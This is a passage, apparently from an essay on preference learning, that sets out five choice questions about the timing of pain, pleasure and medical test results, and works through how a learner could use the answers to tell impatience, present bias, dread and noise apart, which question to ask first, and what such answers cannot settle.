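2. Pleasure: the patient has won a dinner at a good restaurant. Tonight or in four weeks?
3. Useless news: a test result will arrive as a one-word text message and cannot affect treatment. Today or in four weeks?
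4. Useless news with a price: the same choice, but the patient gets $5 for choosing today.
5. Commitment before useful news: a scan will show how likely exercises are to help the patient's knee. The patient will have the scan either way. Decide about the exercises next month, or fix now what to do after each possible result?

Suppose a patient with a preference acts on it 80 percent of the time, and $5 exactly offsets the dread of hearing the result today. The noisy patient picks at random, whatever the price. The table shows the chance of choosing the later date or, in question 5, the commitment. The figures illustrate the design and are not estimates.

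| Question | Impatient | Present-biased | Dreading | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pain later | 80% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 2. Pleasure later | 20% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 3. Useless news later | 50% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| 4. Useless news later, losing $5 | 20% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 5. Commit before useful news | 50% | 80% | 50% | 50% |

No single question is enough to tell these explanations apart. The injection question separates dread from impatience because there is no relief to look forward to. The dinner question tests whether an impatient patient wants good things soon, since a dreading patient who also savors would put the dinner off. Asking about useless news cannot distinguish impatience from noise, but adding $5 can, because an impatient patient has no reason to turn the money down.

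In question 5, both options include the scan, so dread of the result cannot explain a preference for committing. But a patient who expects to distort the news, as in Salonia's model, might also commit, and a present-biased patient will commit only if they foresee the problem. To detect a naive patient, who doesn't foresee it, the learner can repeat question 1 with both dates moved a month later. An impatient patient will still prefer the later date, while a present-biased one will no longer care much which date they get.

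The answer "later" to question 3 depends on dread growing faster than the risk, as 100p² does. A patient whose dread grows like √p would choose "today", and so would a curious patient. The learner should therefore treat an uneven split in either direction as evidence of feelings about beliefs, and use question 1 to help decide whether those feelings include dread.

### Updating on the answers

The patient at the start chose pain today and news in four weeks. If the same patient gave those answers to questions 1 and 3, the probability of this pair in the table is 64 percent for a dreading patient, 25 percent for a noisy one and 10 percent for each of the other two types. A learner that started with equal probabilities for the four types would now assign 59 percent to dread and 23 percent to noise, so the answers are some evidence for dread but don't rule out noise.

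More answers help. Suppose the learner asks the patient about ten different useless test results, and the patient says "later" to eight. The probability of a particular sequence with eight "later" answers is

- 0.8⁸ × 0.2² = 0.0067 if the patient says "later" 80 percent of the time
- 0.5¹⁰ = 0.00098 if the patient has no preference

The answers favour the 80 percent tendency by about 6.9 to 1. Starting again from equal odds, the probability of dread rises from 25 to 70 percent. With a starting assumption that only one patient in twenty was of the dreading type, it would rise from 5 to 27 percent.

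Suppose the patient also chooses "today" for eight of ten different injections. These answers favour dread over noise by another 6.9 to 1, and over impatience or present bias by 4,096 to 1. Starting from equal odds, the probability of dread reaches 98 percent. A habit of saying "later" couldn't explain both sets of answers. But the calculation treats every answer as independent, and a patient who remembers earlier answers may repeat them to be consistent.

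### Choosing which question to ask

Patients will not answer dozens of questions, so the learner has to choose. Payró and Piermont (2024), in *Modeling the Modeler*, set out three principles for choosing experiments on preferences:

- An experiment that narrows down a person's preferences further is better.
- Two experiments that could lead to the same conclusions are equally good.
- The value of a conclusion does not depend on what the experiment would have revealed about a different person.

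They prove that, under a standard assumption about choosing between experiments at random, an analyst who follows these principles ranks experiments by the expected value of what they reveal. The analyst still has to decide what is worth knowing. One option is to value every reduction in uncertainty equally and measure it in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss.

Payró and Piermont assume each answer rules out some preferences with certainty, but the same measure works for noisy answers. Identifying one of four equally likely types takes 2 bits. With the percentages in the table, one answer to question 1 provides 0.19 bits on average, compared with 0.07 for question 2 or 4 and 0.05 for question 3 or 5, so the learner should start with question 1, the injection.

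The best question changes as the learner finds out more. Once only impatience and present bias remain, the first four questions can't tell them apart, and only the commitment question helps. If only dread and noise remain, questions 1 and 3 are equally useful. For each of the four types, the predictions for questions 2 and 4 are the same, so either question separates the types equally well, though only question 4 measures how strong the dread is.

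The best question also depends on the purpose. An assistant that only has to decide when to pass on test results should ask question 3, even though question 1 reveals more about the patient's type. Payró and Piermont's theory allows for this, because the analyst can assign zero value to distinctions that do not matter for the task.

### What the answers cannot settle

Asking a patient each of the five questions once provides at most 0.44 of the 2 bits needed to identify the patient's type. The learner can pool answers from several patients, but this can hide differences between them. Eight "later" answers from one patient suggest that this patient dreads the news, while eight from ten different patients might come from eight who dread it and two who are curious. An assistant that delayed everyone's results would then be wrong about the two. Real patients may also be impatient, present-biased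 and fearful all at once, so a learner should estimate the strength of each motive instead of sorting people into four types.

Questions can also create the feelings they measure. A patient who had forgotten about a test may start to worry when asked when they would like the result. In the Bonn experiment, people were less keen on early news about electric shocks when a quiz distracted them, and ten questions about test results would have the opposite effect. The $5 offer may add to the worry, because patients may wonder why anyone would pay them to listen. The learner could ask some patients only one question, chosen at random, and compare their answers with those of patients who answer all five. It could also let patients set when results arrive and record what they choose without prompting, although this brings back some of the problems of learning from observed choices.

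Finally, choices cannot show whether dread should count as part of a patient's welfare. Suppose a patient's answers show that they would give up $5 to hear a useless result in four weeks instead of today. One assistant might count the dread and wait, while another might treat it as a mistake that the patient will get over and send the result at once. Both accept the same estimate of f, and no further choice between dates or tests would show that either was wrong. Whether dread should count is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say observation cannot supply. The clinic can ask patients whether they want an assistant to act on their dread, but it still has to decide what to do if a patient says no and then keeps choosing "later".
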